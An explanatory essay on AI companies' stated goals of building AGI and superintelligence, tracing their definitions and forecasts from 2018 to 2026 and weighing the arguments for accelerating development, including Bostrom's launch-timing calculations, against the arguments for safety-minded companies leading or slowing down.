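# AI companies' push for superintelligence, and whether it makes AI safer or riskier

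## What the AI companies say they are building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most paid work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. There is no agreed test for either. Six companies say they are working towards one or both: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram; Microsoft; and xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023. People in the field use "frontier companies" to mean those that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

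The heads of these companies have also told the public that AGI or superintelligence is near, that progress is speeding up, and that building it quickly is right or at least unavoidable. We call this the acceleration narrative. People disagree fiercely over whether this narrative makes a good outcome more or less likely, and a fair amount of the disagreement is about who said what, in which year, and with which hedges.

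### The terms

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The model becomes an agent when developers give it tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and let it pursue a goal over many steps. For example, an agent can open a user's files and fill in a tax return, while a chatbot only explains how to do it.

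Alignment usually means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a stricter standard in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), asking for a robust guarantee that AI systems will act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure was the social media feed, whose algorithm serves a person's short-term wish to keep scrolling so well that it defeats their longer-term wishes. Such a feed may do exactly what its developer intended, and so be aligned in the usual sense but not in Altman's.

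In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. It is "full" when no human takes part. In June 2025 Altman claimed only a "larval version" of it, meaning that people were using AI tools to do AI research faster. He said this was not the same as a system updating its own code unaided.

AI companies define AGI differently, and OpenAI's own definition has changed. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under that definition, winning at chess or passing an exam is not enough; the system has to do the jobs better than people, with little supervision. A later OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, instead uses "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that doesn't mention either autonomy or work. In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, Altman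 called AGI a "weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. This is a lower standard than the charter's, which requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Someone using the 2025 definition could therefore announce AGI years before someone applying the charter's definition to the same system.

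Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term and avoids it. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, wrote instead of "powerful AI", and was unusually specific about it:

- It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", among them biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything a person has when working remotely (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), and can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks.
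- It has no body, though it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or together.

Amodei summarized his "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The last item on his list matters most for scale, because one million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of work in a year. By that measure, powerful AI is closer to what others call superintelligence than to a competent office worker. It also differs from OpenAI's AGI, since a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. A system might outperform people at most paid work without matching a Nobel laureate, and a genius-level system without a body might fail the charter's test if enough valuable work turns out to require physical labor.

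AGI has no universally accepted definition, as Time noted when reporting on Altman's forecasts. For a while this vagueness mattered legally, because some terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on AGI. Altman said in a footnote to *Three Observations* that his loose use of the word was not meant to alter the definitions in that contract.

Superintelligence is, if anything, defined more loosely than AGI. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders defined it as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", a definition that carries over every uncertainty about AGI and doesn't specify how much more capable "dramatically" means. When Meta adopted the term in the summer of 2025, Fortune (2025) defined it as AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks. Four weeks later, Fortune described it as AI that vastly surpasses people in virtually all domains, including social skills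 and general wisdom, and called the term vague. A system slightly better than people at most cognitive tasks would meet the first Fortune definition but fall far short of the second.

### From the charter to the "AGI era"

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI called the timeline to AGI uncertain and worried that late-stage development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It also said it must stay at the cutting edge itself, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The two commitments are compatible only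 while no rival qualifies for OpenAI's help.

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Altman wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wrote of existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover, and made three proposals. First, the leading developers should coordinate, perhaps through a joint project set up by governments or by agreeing to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Second, an international authority, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, should inspect and audit any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. Third,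 someone had to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open research question.

Musk has usually given the shortest timelines. In March 2024 he wrote on X, his social network, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029.

On 23 September 2024, Altman made his best-known forecast in *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), writing that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)". The phrase made headlines, including *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away* (Morris, 2024). The sentence continued, as OODA Loop quoted it, "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there". Two thousand days from the forecast ends in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. Read generously, the forecast was that superintelligence was possible by the end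 of the decade or a little after, but Altman expressed confidence only that it would arrive eventually.

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* a few weeks later. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. The essay describes the five to ten years after it arrives, supposing that everything goes right. He argued that the speed of cell growth, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws, habits and physics would all keep a superior intelligence from transforming the world in seconds or days, as some people expect. He also disagreed with those who expect AI to add very little. A tiny number of discoveries, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, drive much of the progress in biology, and the same few researchers tend to make them, so he argued that far more talent could multiply the rate of such discoveries by ten or more. He explained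 that Anthropic says more about risks than benefits because people's actions can greatly change the risks, while market forces already push the benefits forward.

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, wrote in *Reflections* that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and had begun to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Seven years earlier the company had called the timeline uncertain, and Altman's claim to know the method marked a change in tone. He thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" during 2025. He also restated OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger models so that developers and society learn from each before the next arrives.

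Google DeepMind's researchers used more measured language in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (April 2025). They described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and said it could arrive within the coming years. Cognitive tasks exclude manual work, so this definition sets yet another threshold.

*The Gentle Singularity* followed on 10 June 2025. Altman opened it with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, and a takeoff, in this field, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The rest of the essay is calmer than its reputation. Altman expected systems in 2026 that could work out novel insights, and perhaps robots in 2027 that could do tasks in the physical world. He also thought that people in the 2030s would still love their families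 and swim in lakes. He proposed solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without concentrating it in any one person, company or country.

Meta joined the push for superintelligence late. On 30 June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in a memo that he was merging the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. The memo, which Fortune printed in full, names eleven researchers from rival companies and gives the goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone". A month later, in a public letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". He contrasted his plan with that of unnamed others who, he said, want to automate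 all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on a dole.

Microsoft describes its goal as "humanist" superintelligence. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a superintelligence team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He promised systems that would stay under human control and serve people, and he rejected the idea of a race to AGI.

On 11 December 2025, Altman wrote in *Ten years*, an essay for OpenAI's tenth anniversary, that in ten more years "we are almost certain to build superintelligence". This prediction is much more confident than his earlier one of a few thousand days and gives a later date, but the two are consistent. In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion to his earlier essay, about the dangers of powerful AI rather than the benefits. He kept his definition of powerful AI and thought it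 might be as little as one or two years away, though possibly much further.

Some researchers doubt that models built on text can ever reach general intelligence, but in April 2026 Brockman told the newsletter Big Technology that OpenAI had "definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI". According to the news site index.vn, however, a new set of OpenAI principles from the same year gives AGI far less emphasis than the company's 2018 charter did. The charter uses the term twelve times.

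In the summer of 2026 Zuckerberg expanded his letter into a political philosophy, first in the Wall Street Journal and then at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on Monday 10 August (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wrote that people would use superintelligence "in the next few years". He rejected alignment in Altman's collective sense, arguing that people's values conflict, so no single system could be benevolent to everyone, however long it stayed in the laboratory. In his view, a balance of power keeps people safe. He gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer, which would make the courts unfair if only one person had it but fairer than they are now if everyone did. This reasoning suits a courtroom, where each side can answer the other, better than it suits an engineered disease. Zuckerberg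 conceded that biological risk calls for extra humility because history offers so few precedents.

On Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the training run was its largest ever, used more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas, and was the first in which other AI models played a significant part in supervising the training. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman told the press briefing he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but that users could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." In a fuller account from The New Stack, quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Brockman hedged more, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission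 concept or spiritual concept".

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in a way that somebody could in principle check, job by job. In the remarks that reached print, Brockman did not claim that Astra had met that definition. He stated a personal belief at a product launch. That belief may be reasonable, but citing 3 September as the day OpenAI announced AGI overstates what he said.

Within ten days of the briefing, the heads of several of these companies had called for a slower pace. Amodei argued for this in an essay dated 12 September, and Altman said he agreed.

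### Four claims in one story

The acceleration narrative sounds like a single thesis. It combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

**It is near.** "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence," Altman wrote in June 2025. The claim is about dates, and the statements above attach very different strengths to it: "conceivable" in 2023, "possible" in 2024, "almost certain" at the end of 2025, though for a span of ten years. They also concern different things. A forecast of powerful AI in Amodei's sense and a forecast of AGI in the sense of *Three Observations* can both name 2026 without agreeing about anything else. (Whether the forecasts have come true is a separate matter, and depends on measurements.)

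In the same essay, Altman predicted that the "rate of technological progress will keep accelerating". People make two arguments for this kind of prediction and often treat them as one.

The first is economic. In *Three Observations*, Altman said that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He also said that linear increases in intelligence produce faster-than-exponential growth in social and economic value. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop.

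Taken alone, the observation about logarithms is discouraging. If intelligence $I$ depends on resources $R$ as $I = k \log_{10} R$, each further gain of size $k$ takes ten times the resources of the one before. Whether the investment pays off then depends on how fast value grows with intelligence. If value were exponential in intelligence, $V = e^{aI}$, it would equal $R^{ak/\ln 10}$, and returns would outgrow spending only if that exponent exceeded 1. If value grows faster than every exponential, it also grows faster than every power of $R$, so large enough spending pays off whatever the constants are. The case for investing therefore depends almost entirely on the third observation, the one about value, and Altman gave no figures for it. For the falling cost, he cited a drop of about 150 times in the price per unit of text between early 2023 and mid-2024. For the logarithm, he could point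 to scaling laws, the measured regularities that link a model's performance to its size and training.

The economic argument, even if it holds, shows only that growth can continue. The case for acceleration in the strict sense depends on the second argument, a feedback loop in which AI helps with AI research, the better AI helps more, and a decade of research might fit into a year or a month. Amodei's list of bottlenecks applies here, because even if AI made the thinking a hundred times faster, a laboratory would still have to wait for its chips and experiments.

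**It will be hugely beneficial.** The companies' leaders agree on how large the benefits could be, but almost every version of this claim is conditional, and the conditions differ. "The future can be vastly better than the present," Altman wrote. He promised abundance given "good governance", and put solving alignment ahead of distribution. Amodei described a world in which everything goes right. Zuckerberg expected good results if superintelligence reaches everyone and worse ones if a few institutions hold it.

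One argument for building superintelligence is that someone will build it anyway. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders gave two reasons for building a technology they considered so dangerous: its benefits, and their belief that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". They argued that the rewards are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more groups are trying. Stopping them all, they said, would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work either. Amodei has written that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", unless the risks derail everything. By July 2026, Zuckerberg was treating superintelligence as certain, writing in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question of the age "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it" (quoted in Washington Examiner's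 *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026).

The argument that superintelligence is hard to stop, and that a company should therefore build it fast, also needs the premise that the company will do better with the technology than whoever would otherwise get there first. Something that is hard to stop may still be possible to slow. The 2023 essay proposed a yearly cap on capability growth a few paragraphs before it argued that a halt would probably fail. It is also peculiar that the people who call the building of superintelligence inevitable are among the few who are building it.

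A person can accept any one of the four claims and reject another. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, but he doubts the benefit and denies that the outcome is fixed. In his reply to Zuckerberg's August essay, which Chan and Ortutay reported, he asked what makes Meta think that anyone could control something exponentially smarter than people, and he urged governments to arrange a pause. Someone else could expect great good from AI and think superintelligence is decades away. Even people inside a frontier company can accept some of the claims without the others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) posted on 7 September that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other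 AI, which is the fourth claim. He added that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes.

People have combined these claims into five main views. Some want to build the most advanced AI as fast as possible because they think delay would mean more deaths and less wealth, or let a rival take the lead. Others think that if someone is going to build it, the companies most worried about safety should lead. A third group, which since September 2026 has included the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, wants to slow the most advanced systems so that safety work can keep up. Campaigners such as Aguirre, along with a number of scientists, want work on superintelligence to stop. Some critics distrust all talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful and however soon it is expected, because they think such talk serves the companies that engage in it.

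## The case for building AI as fast as possible

Some people want AI companies to build more advanced systems as fast as they can, and want governments not to interfere. The most committed belong to an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its earliest known document is a newsletter that four pseudonymous users of X published in May 2022. One of the four, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use, and he thinks AGI is the way to do it. Members of the movement call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", oppose regulation, and mostly consider the risk of extinction by AI negligible.

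For Verdon, speed is good almost in itself. The movement's founders draw on a theory in physics about how life began, which says that the universe tends towards disorder and that living things speed this up by using energy. On this view, a civilisation that spreads and uses more energy is furthering what would happen anyway. This is the weakest part of the view, because the universe is also heading for the death of every star, and that isn't a reason to bring it about sooner.

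Other accelerationists make more ordinary arguments. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who put "e/acc" in his X profile, published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. In it, he praised free markets for lifting people out of poverty and wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023).

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models. On 15 September 2026, he told a conference in San Francisco, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." Amodei had argued for a slower pace earlier in the same keynote. *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported both speeches. Three days later, Huang urged companies to push on despite the warnings, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"* (2026). He added that speed should not mean releasing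 unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. A slowdown would cost Huang money, which doesn't refute his argument but is a reason not to rely on his word about the risks.

Zuckerberg's view is milder. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that in mid-September he implied the industry has no need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. On this view, a company can delay a model it is worried about without the whole industry slowing down.

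### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen's manifesto says that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder." 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* replied that he was fighting a strawman. A Fortune columnist (2023) asked who was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI could end. Those are fair questions, but there is a much better argument behind the slogan, and it can be quantified.

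The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's death toll at 170,000 people a day. That comes to about 60 million a year out of some 8 billion, or 0.75%. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, and that only people now alive count. Let $p_0$ be the chance that launching it today kills everyone, and $p_1$ the chance if the launch comes a year later. Launching today kills an expected fraction $p_0$ of humanity. Waiting loses 0.75% for certain, and then exposes the survivors to $p_1$. So waiting saves lives only if

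$$p_0 > 0.0075 + 0.9925\,p_1, \quad\text{or}\quad p_0 - p_1 > 0.0075\,(1 - p_1).$$

When the risk is small, this means a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. By this standard, someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it should wait, because the delay would cut the risk by 1 point. If they thought the risk was 5%, the same rate of progress would cut it by only 0.5 points, so they should not wait. Anyone who puts the whole risk below 0.75% should reject a year's delay, because even eliminating the risk would not justify it.

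Huang appears to be in that last group. He put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). Weeks earlier, he had said that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since a laboratory can lose control of a system without the world ending. He also said it was irresponsible and unscientific to predict that AI could destroy humanity within a few years, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). But his estimate covers only the years to 2030, and the calculation must also include the risk that a launch causes harm later.

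How robust is the 0.75? It depends on several assumptions, and some of them matter far more than others.

The threshold assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death. If it would prevent only half, the threshold halves, to about 0.38 points. A slow rollout matters less, because even if cures take five years to reach patients, a year's delay still pushes them back by a year. The number of deaths other medicine could prevent in the meantime matters more, which is why the Fortune columnist's question about medical AI is a good one. If narrower medical AI, which a pause on superintelligence could leave alone, would prevent a third of deaths, the delay would be responsible for only the other two thirds, and the threshold would drop to 0.5 points.

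The calculation also counts all deaths equally, although many of the people who die in a given year are old and extinction would kill children too. If we count years of life instead, much of the case for speed depends on a cure for ageing. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years. If superintelligence cured diseases but didn't stop ageing, and those who would have died this year gained ten years each, the threshold would fall below 0.2 points. If it stopped ageing altogether, someone who died this year would lose as many centuries as anyone else, and the threshold would go back up to about 0.75.

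Accelerationists care at least as much about wealth as about longevity. Suppose superintelligence immediately made life twice as good but didn't lengthen it. A person with 40 years left would have the equivalent of 80 present-day years if it launched now, and 79 if it launched a year later. To make up for that loss of one part in 80, on these grounds alone, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by 1.25 percentage points, which is more than the deaths would require. The argument from wealth is strongest if superintelligence doesn't extend lives, because a year of missed prosperity would matter little to someone who lived for 1,400 years.

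Individuals also differ widely from the average. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05 to 0.08% chance of dying each year, so a year's wait is worthwhile for them even if it cuts the risk from AI by slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone with a one in ten chance of dying this year would need a cut of around ten percentage points. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

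### Who counts, and when to launch

The decision to count only people now alive matters more than any of these changes. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) also counts people who could live in the future, and its first half reads like an argument for acceleration. Stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. If humanity could settle the local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even on Bostrom's most conservative estimate. It seems to follow that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should hurry.

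Bostrom argued that the opposite follows. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a delay would lose a tiny share of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A one-year delay is then worth it if it cuts the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. This threshold is several million times lower than the earlier one of 0.75 percentage points, solely because of which people are counted.

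The accelerationist's case is stronger because people might die out from some other cause while they wait, such as a war or an engineered disease that superintelligence could have averted. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 0.1% a year. Then even someone who counts all future people should want a year's delay only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021) modelled this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles.

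The 2003 paper also said that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed. Bostrom's 2026 paper works out that case in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play stays healthy, and humanity doesn't have that option.

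In his simplest model, which gives the most notorious number, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With superintelligence, he supposes, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when $(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$, which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

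Bostrom does not think people should accept a 97% risk. Critics of the paper pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, a deal that killed 97% of humanity for certain and gave the remaining 3% very long lives would be worth taking. Bostrom answered that the model identifies only the conditions under which life expectancy goes up, and that it leaves out how the gains are shared and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth.

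The more useful models ask how long to wait. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch, $m_1$ the rate after a successful one, and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is then

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right),$$

or at once, if the expression in the brackets is 1 or less. Some of the resulting waits are:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
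|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is most worthwhile when safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost none, waiting does little to make AI safer.

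These waits depend heavily on the death rate $m_0$, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual 0.75%. He derives it from 40 years of remaining life by assuming a constant death rate, but real death rates are low for most people and climb with age. His figure therefore exaggerates how many people die in the first years of a delay. For a starting risk of 20% and a yearly cut of 10%, the table gives a wait of eight months, while a death rate of 0.75% gives about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, but a realistic answer is still several years. With either death rate, the advice at a starting risk of 5% is to launch at once.

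Caring less about the distant future also lengthens the recommended waits. With a discount of 3% a year, a 50% starting risk and no safety progress, the advice changes from launching at once to never launching. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and stressed that the paper omits factors that a full judgment would need.

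Most readers still took it as a case for speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) with the advice that "we should go for it". The mathematician Olle Häggström discussed it in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's own slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his richer models, the best course is often to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for some months, or a few years, before deploying it widely, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system.

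This is a long way from Huang's position. It also requires somebody to be able to stop at the end, which Bostrom acknowledges is a practical difficulty. A developer with a lead can use it to take precautions, but he thinks the current leader, whoever that is, is only a few months ahead. If every company goes as fast as it can until AGI arrives, it is hard to see who will be able to pause.

### Many builders or a few

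Accelerationists expect AGI to be safest when many AGIs compete in a market, so they reject the calculation above, which treats humanity as a single agent deciding on one launch. Their reasons don't depend on how many lives would be lost to a delay. They argue that customers will drop a system that doesn't serve them, so developers have to make systems that do. They also argue that if one system misbehaves, others of similar strength can resist it, and that nobody ends up holding all the power. Andreessen's manifesto, which Naked Capitalism's *Why Are Our Tech Overlords Who Promise Utopia So Eager to Build* (2025) quotes at length, claims that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels". Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument is similar.

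This argument is strong when the danger is that a single company or government will control the only superintelligence. It is much weaker when the danger is accidents or misuse. Customers can stop buying a product that harms them, but they have little reason to stop buying one that helps somebody else make a weapon. They can also be satisfied with a product that isn't safe, as Altman's example of the social media feed shows.

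The number of builders also counts against this argument if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of $n$ builders independently has a chance $q$ of causing one, the chance of at least one is $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q$ at 1%, five builders give a risk of 4.9%, and fifty give 39%. Accelerationists assume instead that other AI systems would contain the failure. Which assumption is right can depend on the danger. A bank's AI systems may well stop another AI from emptying its accounts, but an engineered virus favours whoever attacks first, because it spreads before anybody has a vaccine. By conceding the biological risk, Zuckerberg gives up the argument for the danger where it matters most.

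It is also unclear whether leaving the market alone would produce many frontier AI developers. Very few companies can pay for a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's, and this cost has already kept their number small without any licensing.

Accelerationists reply that regulation would leave even fewer people in control of AI. A company with a large legal department can meet licensing requirements that would put a start-up out of business, and a government that decides who may build AI gains a great deal of power. Bostrom lists worse risks from a pause. If it exempted national security, AI work could move into the military, where the public would see less of it and the risk of an AI-assisted coup would be greater. Enforcing a pause everywhere might require a system of control that outlasts its purpose and moves the world towards totalitarianism.

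This reply is a serious objection, but only to particular rules. The threshold for inspections that OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023 would apply to a handful of very large companies and not to start-ups. As Bostrom notes, a leading developer that chooses to slow down needs no regulator. The reply also leaves out what could happen without any rules. If superintelligence is as powerful as its builders expect, whoever gets there first, accountable to nobody, may gain more power than any licensing office has ever had. Someone who fears concentrated power has to compare that danger with the danger of a powerful regulator, and accelerationists tend to consider only the regulator.

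Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, who interviewed both Amodei and Huang on stage, later took a middle position, saying that the laboratories can set their own pace but must be held accountable. Accountability after the event works well for harms that a company can pay for, but it does nothing about a harm so severe that no lawsuit could follow.

### The lead over China

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for a slower pace, reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (Anews, 2026) quotes his answer that the United States is leading China and he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that authorities "can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never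 materialise. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), he also argued that winning would itself help deal with the risks.

Trump didn't spell out his reasoning, but it is presumably that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, superintelligence still arrives, perhaps only slightly later, and a rival government controls it. Americans would lose out from the delay without becoming safer. In the earlier calculation, $p_1$ could be higher than $p_0$, because waiting a year changes who launches. If so, slowing down alone would make extinction more likely, and it couldn't be justified however many future people we count.

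This argument works only if China is racing for the same thing, which is disputed, and would take less care than the American companies do. It also assumes that the two countries can't slow down together. Bostrom thinks they might manage a limited slowdown, in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest computing centres are idle.

Even if all these premises are true, the argument supports staying ahead of China, which is a weaker goal than going as fast as possible. Trump says the United States is already ahead. A country with a two-year lead could spend a year on safety and still arrive first, though a two-month lead would be too short for that.

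## The case that safety-minded companies should lead

A lead makes the world safer only if whoever holds it uses some of it for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both claim they would. Both also warn that AI could end in catastrophe, so they have had to explain why they should build it anyway.

Safety-minded companies give four reasons for building AI themselves. A careful company should build it because otherwise a careless one will. Releasing models one step at a time teaches developers and the public how to handle them. Starting early prevents a sudden jump later. And a responsible company in the lead raises its rivals' standards. A person can accept some of these reasons and reject others.

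### If somebody will build it anyway

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI promised to act as if the risks of AGI were existential. It also wrote that society neither could nor should stop developing AGI forever, because the benefits are so great. The word "forever" makes this easy to defend, since it leaves room for a ten-year halt. Amodei made a stronger claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He also thought it reckless to go too fast, and said Anthropic has looked for a middle way.

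Even if AI is inevitable, that is a reason to help build it only if the outcome depends on who builds it. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it does. He disagreed with people who imagine that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks much of that chance depends on developers' safeguards against misuse, care in training, ability to see what is happening inside a model, and willingness to hold models back.

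If Amodei is right, a careful company still has to weigh two effects of joining in. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company that reaches superintelligence first has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one 15%. Suppose also that when one more careful company enters, the chance that a careful company gets there first rises by 30 percentage points. The entry then cuts the overall risk by 30% of 10 points, which is 3 points. But a new competitor also makes everyone hurry. If $\Delta$ is the change in the chance that a careful company wins, $r_b$ and $r_a$ are the risks from a careless and a careful winner, and $h$ is the risk that the extra hurry adds whoever wins, entering makes the world safer only if

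$$\Delta\,(r_b - r_a) > h.$$

In the example, the careful company should stay out if the hurry adds more than 3 points. The companies' essays give no figures for these quantities. Each company also judges its own carefulness. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, whose charter already expressed concern about a race, and started another frontier company. Anyone who distrusts the existing companies can use the same argument to justify starting another, and every new entrant adds to the hurry.

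Anthropic has a further reason for building, which is research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it argued that safety researchers need the largest models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
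- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will want compelling evidence, and Anthropic expects that only large models can provide it.

Anthropic also said that access to another company's model as a customer isn't enough for safety research, because researchers who study or retrain a model's internals have to develop models themselves. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* that a failed training run or a shortage of computing power could threaten the company's safety work.

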